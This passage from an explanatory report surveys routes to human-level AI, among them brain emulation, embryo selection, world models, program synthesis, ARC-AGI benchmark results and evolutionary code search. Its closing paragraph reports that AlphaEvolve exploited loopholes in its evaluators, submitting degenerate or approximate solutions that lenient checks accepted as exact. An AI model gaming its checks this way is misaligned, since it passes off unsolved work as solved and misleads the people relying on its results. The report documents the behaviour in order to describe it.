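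Its weaker premise is that the algorithm would arrive late and need little compute. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the most valuable new methods look unremarkable when tested with little compute, and a laboratory learns their value only by running them at scale. The first system to reach HLMI would then probably be about as large as its developer could afford, with far fewer copies and less room for a jump. Efficiency gains would make it cheaper over the following months or years. The chance to take over other people's chips is also shrinking. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic have a fifth of the world's AI compute today and grow a third faster than the industry. Within five years they would hold about 80% of it, and there would be few chips left for a new algorithm to use that they were not already using.

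## Copying the brain: emulation, brain-like designs and enhanced humans

Whole brain emulation means running a model of a scanned brain on a computer. It is attractive because nobody would have to discover how intelligence works. Engineers would need to know only what the parts of a brain do and how they connect, and the model should then be intelligent, as people are. So far researchers have come close to this only for a few circuits in very small brains.

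### From a brain to a program

The standard plan comes from a roadmap by two Oxford researchers, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). Its main steps are:

1. **Preserve and scan.** Technicians fix a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice under a microscope.
2. **Trace.** Software lines up the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. People then correct its mistakes.
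3. **Infer behaviour.** Researchers work out from each cell's shape and chemistry how readily it fires, and whether each synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron, and how strongly.
4. **Simulate.** A computer updates every neuron and synapse in tiny steps of time, while a simulated body supplies sensations and carries out movements.
5. **Check.** Researchers compare the model with recordings from living brains and with behaviour. They could, for instance, train an animal before scanning it and see whether the emulation remembers the training.

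An emulation must reproduce the original's behaviour for the same internal reasons. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory, or lack it for the same reason the writer did.

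### How much detail is enough

Somebody who emulates an old computer copies its logic and ignores the voltages in its circuits. Emulating a brain depends on a similar cut-off, a scale below which the details stop mattering. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels, each of which would need more data and more computation than the one before:

| Level | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|
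| 1–2 | What whole brain regions do and how they connect |
| 3 | The average activity of groups of neurons |
| 4 | Single neurons and the moments at which they fire |
| 5 | Also the currents and voltages in different parts of each neuron |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of signalling chemicals and other small molecules |
| 7–9 | Also proteins, gene activity and the arrangement of protein complexes |
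| 10–11 | Single molecules, and finally quantum effects |

At a workshop in Oxford in 2007, most participants guessed that levels 4 to 6 would be enough, though two thought that the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. A common level 4 model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, needs only one equation:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

V is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, I is the current arriving from other neurons, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to its resting value, V_rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. This model takes 4 to 40 floating-point operations per simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, at level 5, also tracks the channels that let sodium and potassium through the membrane, and takes a few hundred to well over a thousand operations. Nobody knows which model is good enough, and only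 experiments on small brains can settle the question.

### Why a map of the worm was not enough

The millimetre-long roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. In 1986 White and colleagues published its connectome, or complete wiring diagram, after tracing neurons by hand for about fifteen years. It contains about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which pass current directly between cells. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, concedes that there is still no working emulation of the worm and that critics of brain emulation often point this out (Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, 2026).

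The diagram leaves out most of what a simulation needs, including the strength of each synapse and how each neuron responds to its input. Many of the worm's neurons pass on graded voltages instead of firing. They also release chemicals that affect neurons they aren't directly connected to. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that nobody would have predicted from the wiring.

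The missing values are hard to measure. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and the best recordings capture about half the neurons in a worm held still and fewer than a third in one that moves freely. Pooling data from many worms gives limited help, because up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between worms.

The models have still improved. OpenWorm, a volunteer project begun in 2011, produced a simulated worm that crawls, but its neurons received no sensory feedback from its body. BAAIWorm (2024) added this feedback in a model with 136 neurons and 96 muscles, which zigzags towards an attractive chemical as real worms do. Its builders adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings, so different settings might have fitted just as well. Simeon and colleagues (2024) instead trained ordinary neural networks on recordings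 from 284 worms, without modelling the biology. The networks predicted neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues extrapolate that reaching two minutes would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

### Flies, fish and mice

The fruit fly has turned out to be a better subject. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, but correcting it still took 33 person-years.

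Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a simulation of more than 127,000 integrate-and-fire neurons. They took each connection's strength from its number of synapses and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from predicted neurotransmitters. They fitted only one number, the strength of a single synapse, so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about which neurons take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae. That is impressive with one fitted number, and it suggests that wiring matters more in the fly than experience with the worm had indicated. But both circuits were already well understood, and they run fairly directly from sensation to movement. Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, whereas a living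 brain is always active. The model also can't learn or simulate courtship or flight.

Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network of about 45,000 neurons from the wiring of the fly's visual system, then set the connection strengths by training it to detect movement in film clips. Its neurons developed many of the same response patterns as their counterparts in real flies, such as sensitivity to motion in one direction. Ablation tests showed that these patterns depended on the correct wiring.

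In 2025 Berg and colleagues mapped the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, about 166,000 neurons in all, including the nerve cord's links between the brain and the legs and wings. In the same year Vaxenburg and colleagues built a simulated fly body that walks and flies convincingly, controlled by an artificial network that uses none of the fly's wiring, so lifelike behaviour is weak evidence that anyone has copied a brain.

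The most useful data would include both the brain activity and the brain wiring of the same animal. A team from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single zebrafish larva during nine tasks and then scanned its brain. The team published the recordings in 2025 and expected to finish mapping the wiring in 2026.

The nearest equivalent in a mammal is MICrONS, which covers a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, or about 0.2% of the brain. The consortium recorded roughly 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then imaged the tissue and found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025 people had checked only about 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on recordings from eight mice, and it could predict how individual neurons would respond to new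 videos. The network does not use the wiring, so it is a simulation and not an emulation. Late in 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners simulated a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, on the Fugaku supercomputer. Nobody has mapped the connections of a whole mouse cortex, so they inferred them from partial data, and the main achievement was the scale.

### The distance to a human brain

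A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 1,200 times as many as a mouse's. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged in enough detail to see synapses is a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and the first data release included 104 fully checked cells. The table shows what three whole brains would require. The storage figures are based on two bytes for every cube of tissue 10 nanometres across, and the mapping costs are based on the $100 per neuron that recent projects on small animals have cost.

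| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume | 0.04 mm³ | about 500 mm³ | about 1.2 million mm³ |
| Raw images | 80 terabytes | 1 exabyte (a million terabytes) | 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 billion terabytes) |
| Mapping at $100 per neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Memory to run | One graphics chip | 1–2 terabytes | 1,000–3,000 terabytes |
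| Operations per second | One graphics chip | 5–10 × 10^15 | 10^19 |

The figure of $100 per neuron is optimistic, because correcting the tracing of one mouse neuron currently costs about $1,000. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a price of about one cent per neuron. The price per neuron fell from $16,500 in the worm project of 1986 to about $100 in 2024, halving roughly every five years. At that rate, the further 10,000-fold fall to one cent would take nearly seventy years.

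Better tools give reason to expect faster progress. Google's PATHFINDER, a tracing program released in 2025, cuts human checking by a factor of about 80. Expansion microscopy swells tissue with a polymer until synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes, and the non-profit E11 Bio labels neurons with combinations of proteins so that software can tell them apart. Schons estimates that, with checking automated, a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and a first human one about $100 billion at today's equipment prices. Storage may also be manageable. One compression method shrinks such images up to 128-fold, which would reduce the data for a human brain to about 19 exabytes.

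Computing power is the smallest of the obstacles. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much would be needed to match the brain's performance. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 signals a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second in total. At 1 to 100 operations per signal, that comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 below 10%. A single Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 FLOP per second.

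The 10^19 in the table comes from *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the web summary of the longer report. It is higher partly because a typical emulation updates every neuron and synapse thousands of times a second, even when they are inactive. The number is uncertain. For the mouse, the summary's figure is at least fifty times the one in the full report, and Sandberg and Bostrom's range for a human was 10^15 to 10^30, depending on the level of detail. If 10^19 is right, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 could do the arithmetic for about 150 human brains.

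Moving signals between chips is harder. In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion very simple neurons on 14,012 graphics chips. The model ran between 65 and 119 times slower than a real brain, mainly because the chips had to wait for one another. The team had guessed the wiring from a scan of one member's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells.

The largest gap is in knowing what the neurons do. No foreseeable technology can record every neuron in a living human brain, so researchers would have to infer behaviour from structure. Encouragingly, Holler and colleagues found in 2021 that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength in mouse cortex. But the compute estimates above leave out long-term changes in synapses, so an emulation built to those estimates could not form new memories. Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic composites of many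 brains, without one person's skills. A composite that cannot learn could not do most jobs, so HLMI by this route needs either a faithful copy of a skilled person or a model of learning that nobody has yet.

Schons's optimistic guess is that a convincing mouse emulation will arrive in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. The human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later than that. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also estimates a few decades, but one of the institute's scientists helped write the 2025 report, so the two estimates are hardly independent. Schons doubts that AI will shorten the wait much, because most of the work involves handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows.

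### Would emulation arrive in a jump?

The argument for a jump is that an emulated adult brain might produce only noise or something like a seizure if its synapses were badly wrong, but would have an adult's abilities as soon as they were corrected. Its owners could then run as many copies as their hardware allowed. The economist Robin Hanson has described an economy made up of such copies.

The size of the jump would depend on which requirement is met last. If computers were the last obstacle, the first emulation would run slowly on the most expensive machine in the world and get cheaper over years. If scanning came last, the first scan would be expensive, but copies of it would cost little. The jump would be biggest if an understanding of neurons came last, because the scans and computers would already be available. This is a version of the hardware overhang, and it is more plausible here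 than for neural networks, since understanding looks like the slowest part. Sandberg and Bostrom make the related point that if money arrived after researchers had solved the basic problems, working methods would be scaled up very quickly.

They also give a reason to doubt a jump. The technologies for emulation develop side by side and help one another, and no single one has to come first. The same methods would work on a fly before a mouse and on a mouse before a person, so there would probably be years of warning. A nearly correct brain might also partly work, since living brains tolerate noise and a good deal of damage. Bostrom expects crude, distorted emulations to come before faithful ones.

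The timing of emulation may matter more than any of this. If another route reaches HLMI by the 2030s or 2040s, as many forecasters expect, a later human emulation would add little to what machines could already do, even if it arrived suddenly.

### Borrowing from the brain instead

Research on emulation could also speed up AI without producing an emulation. Bostrom argued in The Conversation that this research would probably contribute to "neuromorphic AI", which borrows some of the brain's principles without copying its details. For example, an engineer who learned how the cortex stores a memory after one experience could apply the idea to AI immediately, without emulating all of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Bostrom thought neuromorphic AI was a worse way to reach HLMI than designing it from mathematical principles, because the builders could succeed without fully understanding what they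 had built.

Neuroscience helped to start the field. In 1943, McCulloch and Pitts based their artificial neurons on real ones. Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980, an ancestor of the networks that later learned to recognise images, imitated cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats. As late as 2015, DeepMind described the way its Atari-playing system learned, by replaying stored experiences, as biologically inspired.

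There is much less evidence that neuroscience has contributed to AI recently. Neither of the two main sources of efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues found in language models came from studying brains. The Transformer's designers wanted a translation system that would train quickly on parallel chips, and the Chinchilla balance came from fitting curves to training runs. Nobody has shown that brains use backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to change each weight. Lately, most of the help has gone from AI to neuroscience, with neural networks used to trace neurons for connectomes and predict activity in mouse cortex.

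That could still change, because people learn from far less data. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, while leading models train on tens of trillions. If text runs short, it would be very useful to know what explains the difference, but nobody knows whether a connectome would reveal it.

### Enhanced humans

One proposed way to get cleverer researchers, who might then hasten HLMI, is to choose among embryos. Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 what parents could gain by fertilising several eggs and choosing the embryo with the best genetic score for intelligence. They assumed that the part of IQ they could predict would vary among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The expected gain is 7.5 multiplied by how far the best of *n* random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations:

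| Embryos to choose from | Best draw above average | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 |

Choosing from 100 embryos instead of 10 adds only about 7 points, and a normal cycle of fertility treatment yields far fewer than 100. The assumed accuracy was also far beyond what geneticists could achieve. Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that using the genetic scores of the time to choose among ten embryos would gain about 2.5 points.

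Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeating the selection in a laboratory, by growing eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the chosen embryos. Five rounds of choosing one in ten might add up to 65 IQ points, but nobody can yet make working human eggs and sperm this way. Even then, a child conceived in 2027 would not begin a research career until around 2052, later than many forecasts for HLMI.

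Brain–computer interfaces involve no such wait, but so far they have only restored abilities, not extended them. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the first three people in Neuralink's trial, all paralysed, used implants with 1,024 electrodes to move a cursor at up to 8 bits per second. Ordinary speech carries about 39 bits per second. A faster connection might not make a healthy person much cleverer, because, as Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence*, the eyes already take in information far faster than people can make sense of it.

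## World models, program synthesis and learning from experience

Some prominent researchers think that language models will never amount to HLMI, however much text and computing power developers give them. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Meta in 2025 to build a different kind of system. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI series of tests around what language models did badly. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, want machines to learn mainly from their own actions. These researchers propose different remedies, but they see much the same gaps in language models.

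A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so it doesn't keep improving on the job for months, as a new employee usually does. It can use information from a job only while that information remains in the text it is processing. Retraining it after every job is difficult because changing the weights to fit new material tends to degrade what the network learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

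Language models also need far more examples than people do. LeCun often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while companies with huge amounts of recorded driving still have no car that can drive itself everywhere.

LeCun's other complaint is that text teaches too little about the physical world. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the arithmetic. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which is 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes of visual data. LeCun concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

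The comparison is weaker than it looks. Most of those 115 terabytes repeat what the child saw a moment earlier, and people born blind grow up to reason as well as anyone else. The leading models also train on images. But video is another very large source of data, which would be useful if text runs short.

### Predicting representations

A world model predicts how a situation will change, especially after an action. The obvious way to build one is to train a network to predict the next frames of a video, but some details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind, are impossible to predict. The network wastes computation on these details or produces a blurred image. LeCun told a computer-vision conference in September that predicting pixels is the wrong problem, according to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*.

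LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder, E, turns a picture x into a list of numbers. A predictor, P, takes those numbers and an action a, and tries to predict the encoding of the next picture, y. Training reduces the error:

error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

The encoder can leave out the leaves, because the system never has to redraw the picture. But if the encoder produced the same numbers for every picture, the error would be zero and the system would have learned nothing. One way engineers prevent this is by adding a penalty that makes the encodings spread out.

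To act, the system encodes a picture of the goal, tries many sequences of actions in the predictor, and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 (2025) on over a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could control robot arms to pick up and place objects in unfamiliar laboratories, with success rates of roughly 65% to 80%.

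*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes a newer JEPA that trains the encoder and predictor together with a part that proposes actions. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve contact with objects, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks, more than half of which it still fails. According to *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026), LeCun and Balestriero reported in another study that October that a small model with suitable data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. The small model would still need much more than that to do a job.

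LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May supported the world-model approach in principle but found current models brittle.

Other world-model laboratories do generate pixels. In September World Labs released Atlas, a Transformer trained on text, images, video and 3D scenes. It can generate up to a minute of video from a photograph while the user steers the camera, and turn recordings of real places into simulations for training robots. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) reports that the model's performance improves with training compute and should continue to. If this approach beats JEPA, world models will be more an application of scaling than an alternative to it.

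### Searching for short programs

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. On this view, a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can achieve it with enough practice data. Chollet favors program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that fits a few examples.

Suppose a program must turn 2 into 5, 3 into 7 and 10 into 21. "Double it and add one" fits all three examples. A program that lists the three answers also fits, but it has no answer for 4. Program search therefore favours the shortest program that fits, because a short program has no room to list the answers.

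Program search is difficult because there are so many candidates. With 100 possible operations, there are 100⁵, or 10 billion, programs of five steps. If a neural network could narrow the choice to five plausible operations at each step, only 3,125 would remain. Chollet wants to combine neural networks with program search, so that the network supplies something like intuition and the search checks each guess exactly. The system could also save the finished program in a library for later problems, which would let it keep learning without changing its existing weights.

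### Learning from experience

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argue that human data can advance AI only to a point, because it contains only what people have already found out. They want agents that act on the world over one long stream of experience and learn from measured results, such as exam marks, energy use or a patient's heart rate, and much less from human opinions of their answers.

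A basic rule for learning of this kind is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the agent's estimate of how much future reward to expect from situation s. The agent acts, receives reward r and reaches situation s′. Suppose it expected 10, received a reward of 1 and reached a situation it values at 12. With a discount γ of 0.9 on future reward, the result is worth 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, or 1.8 more than expected. If the learning rate α is 0.1, the estimate rises by a tenth of that difference, to 10.18. The agent can make this update after every action without being told the right answer.

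Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more, learning from a program that checked them. Today's reasoning models are also trained on checkable tasks, but in a separate phase, on problems their developers supply, and then their weights stop changing. The system Sutton proposes would keep learning while in use.

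The main objection to learning from experience is that it is slow outside mathematics and games. A machine can check millions of proofs in a day, but a medical treatment may take years to show results. An agent that had to learn everything by trial and error would also do a lot of damage first. Even AlphaProof began with human proofs, and text is an easy way to reach the level where practice becomes useful. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much a system should learn from human text and how much from experience.

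### The ARC-AGI tests

ARC-AGI gives the best evidence on learning from few examples. A puzzle in the first version, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a small example in the style of one of them, with G for green, Y for yellow and dots for black:

```
Input              Output
. . . . . . .      . . . . . . .
. G G G . G .      . G G G . G .
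. G . G . . G      . G Y G . . G
. G G G . G .      . G G G . G .
. . . . . . .      . . . . . . .
```

The rule is to fill closed shapes with yellow. A program for this would start at the edge of the grid, mark every black cell it can reach through other black cells, and paint the remaining black cells yellow.

The second version, from 2025, uses puzzles that combine several rules or apply a rule differently depending on context. The third, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to explore, guess the goal, work out what each action does and make a plan. People can solve all the games, and a system scores 100% only if it solves them in about as few actions as people need.

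ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, run by the foundation behind the tests, plots scores against cost, because a system that solves a puzzle by spending thousands of dollars on it isn't learning efficiently. The results up to this month include the following:

| Version | Date | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2024 | OpenAI o3 (preview) | 87.5% | about $4,500 a puzzle |
| 1 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 a puzzle |
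| 1 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | $7.17 a puzzle |
| 2 | November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24% | about $0.20 a puzzle |
| 2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 a puzzle |
| 2 | December 2026 | Fields Model, contest winner | 91.3% | about $0.16 a puzzle |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% | $26,000 for the whole test |
| 3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard set-up | 81.2% | – |
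| 3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, own memory system | 100% | – |

The contest figures were obtained under different conditions from the others. Contestants must run their systems offline on modest hardware, which this year means four small Nvidia chips for twelve hours. If each chip rents for about 80 cents an hour, running a system on the 240 hidden puzzles costs about 16 cents per puzzle.

The third version stayed difficult for AI systems for only a few months. Son reported in *ARC Prize benchmark reveals AI systems score under 1%* that the best systems still scored below 1% in May. In September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results for December.

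### Scaling, search or the critics' ideas?

Scaling alone did little to raise scores on the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far more powerful model, scored 5% in 2024. The reasoning model o3 then scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. So most of the improvement came from training models to reason at length, with a smaller gain from trying many answers.

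The best systems have since become much like Chollet's proposal. The Decoder describes a system by the company Poetiq that has GPT-5.2 write a program for each puzzle, runs it, checks it against the examples and repairs the errors. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used a Chinese open model in much the same way and scored 87.2% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Several agents write and test programs separately, and another inspects and revises their answers. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Frieder's agents try a few actions at a time and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, while the model's weights stay fixed.

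GPT-6 Astra did something similar without elaborate outside tools. ARC Prize found that the model wrote the rules of each game as logical statements and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning. This is a world model, though one made of symbols and built by a language model.

Memory affected scores almost as much as the model did. The Decoder reported that in July GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the remedy of keeping the reasoning between moves and summarising old material instead of cutting it off. In December GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard set-up, 30 points less than in OpenAI's own set-up. The critics were right that a system has to keep what it learns, but written notes are enough for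 a game.

The critics' ideas don't deserve all the credit. The contest entrant Tufa Labs, whose agent also writes code, told ARC Prize that its gains came from better underlying models and from letting them see images, and that hand-made tools made it worse. Program search without any neural network performs much worse. Case and Danger tried this in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* and scored 13.3% on the second version's public puzzles, at a cost of only $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with NVARC's neural network, their program reached 31.5%. A scaled language model appears to be the best guide for program search found so far, which Chollet's proposal allowed for but few people expected.

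The puzzles may also not have been entirely new to the models. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, notes that Gemini 3 used the test's standard colour codes in its reasoning without being told what they were, so it had probably seen many similar puzzles in training. Developers can also invent thousands of practice puzzles, so a high score may partly reflect the kind of preparation that Chollet wanted the test to rule out.

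Small networks trained from scratch avoid some of this problem. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained one for an hour and a half on a single gaming chip, using only the puzzles with the test answers hidden. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Learning from so few examples without prior knowledge therefore remains hard, although people have years of experience to draw on when they solve the puzzles.

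### The doubts of 2025 and the results of 2026

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That November Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that an age of scaling had lasted from 2020 to 2025 and that AI was returning to an age of research. He thought a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. He said the problem was that models generalise much worse than people. For example, a model that excels in programming contests can fix one bug, introduce another, and bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

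The following year, language models did better than most of the doubters expected. Besides the ARC-AGI results, OpenAI's agents solved the version of the Navier–Stokes problem that includes an outside force, and Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. These results rule out the strongest form of the criticism, that language models can only repeat or rearrange what people have written.

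They do not settle the survey's question. In early 2025, "current approaches" meant models trained with much less reinforcement learning, and mostly without the memory and tools of today's agents. Respondents who answered "unlikely" could say that new methods made the difference, and those who answered "likely" could say that these methods were extensions of the old ones. Sutskever's distinction has the same weakness, since laboratories did research and scaled up at the same time.

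The criticism that models don't learn on the job has held up better. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that leading models fell short when Epoch AI tried them on its own staff's work, and this weakness may help explain why. Much office work depends on unwritten preferences that people pick up gradually. Notes can record some of these preferences, but perhaps the most important open question for this criticism is whether notes can replace months of practice.

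Chollet's foundation has shifted its focus to invention, which its organisers say AI lacks. They say AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them. They plan to release a fourth test in early 2027 for tasks that require new ideas. They will have to define "new idea" carefully, because many people would have said that proving the Riemann hypothesis required several new ideas.

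In October, LeCun said that today's AI merely replays human knowledge, but he conceded an exception for mathematics and software, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. His explanation is that both consist of sequences of symbols, which language models handle well. He still expects the next breakthrough to come from systems that understand and act in the physical world, as Jo (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*. His best evidence is that machines prove theorems while robots can't do chores that a ten-year-old can do without training.

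This gap matters less under definitions that leave out physical work, and language models are improving in this area too. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75 on an early test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The testers are already adding harder tasks. Even AMI Labs does not propose using world models alone. Its researcher Quentin Garrido suggested in October that factory robots should combine a world model, which predicts the results of an action, with a faster model that chooses movements (김, *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*, 2026). Developers usually build the faster model on a language model that can also process images.

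## Evolving programs and agents that rewrite their own code

Engineers could use a search process to find an intelligent system instead of designing one or copying one from nature. Evolution produced human intelligence through blind variation and selection. Engineers can vary and select with a goal in mind, so it seems they should be able to do the same much faster.

### The argument from evolution

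Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimates how much computation a replay of evolution would take. The estimate assumes that 10^21 creatures with nervous systems were alive at any one time, and that the average one was about as simple as a roundworm, whose nervous system does the equivalent of 10^4 FLOP per second. Over roughly 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41 FLOP. This is 200 trillion times the compute used for Grok 4, the largest training run with a public estimate. Even the run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Sevilla and colleagues thought feasible by 2030 would be 500 billion times too small. According to the wiki article *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had already concluded in 2012 that more than a century of Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, would not be enough.

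Engineers could probably manage with far less, because most of those creatures faced no selection pressure for intelligence. But Cotra's figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate the creatures' environment, so it isn't a firm upper limit.

Shulman and Bostrom also found a deeper problem with the argument. If intelligence evolved on only one suitable planet in a billion, everyone who wondered how easily it evolves would still live on a planet where it had, so our existence doesn't show that evolving intelligence is easy. At those odds, a single replay of Earth's history would almost certainly fail, and a success would take an expected 10^50 FLOP.

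Other intelligent animals provide evidence that largely avoids this problem. People would exist even if octopuses and crows were stupid, and the last common ancestor of people and octopuses was something like a flatworm. Shulman infers that octopus-level intelligence is relatively easy to evolve from such an ancestor. But the step from there to human intelligence might be extremely rare. The flatworm's nervous system might also have been unusually easy to extend, and we would never see the planets where it was not.

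The argument from evolution therefore gives good reason to think that a search can produce intelligence, but little idea of how much computation the search would need. Current projects start from language models, which already contain much of what people know about programming, and nobody is planning to replay evolution in full.

### AlphaEvolve

A random change to a program nearly always breaks it, which held back earlier attempts to evolve software. A language model can instead propose the sort of change that a programmer might try. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses this in a loop:

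1. A person supplies a working program and an evaluator, which is a second program that gives any version of the first a score.
2. The system picks some of the better versions found so far and shows them to a language model.
3. The model proposes a change to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new version and scores it.
5. The system stores the result in a database and returns to step 2.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the model as the source of mutations and the evaluator as the measure of fitness.

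One task was to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can leave its processors idle, so it matters which jobs share a machine. AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for this that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). It also made a heavily used routine in training Gemini, Google's language model, 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. In mathematics, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. On a set of more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in 20%.

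By 2026 Google regularly used AlphaEvolve in designing its AI chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that in two days the system found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

AlphaEvolve also exploits flaws in its evaluators. Terence Tao, who used it on mathematical problems, reported that it found loopholes such as degenerate solutions, or approximate solutions that a lenient evaluator accepted as exact. Tao and his collaborators had to put considerable work into designing evaluators that it could not exploit.

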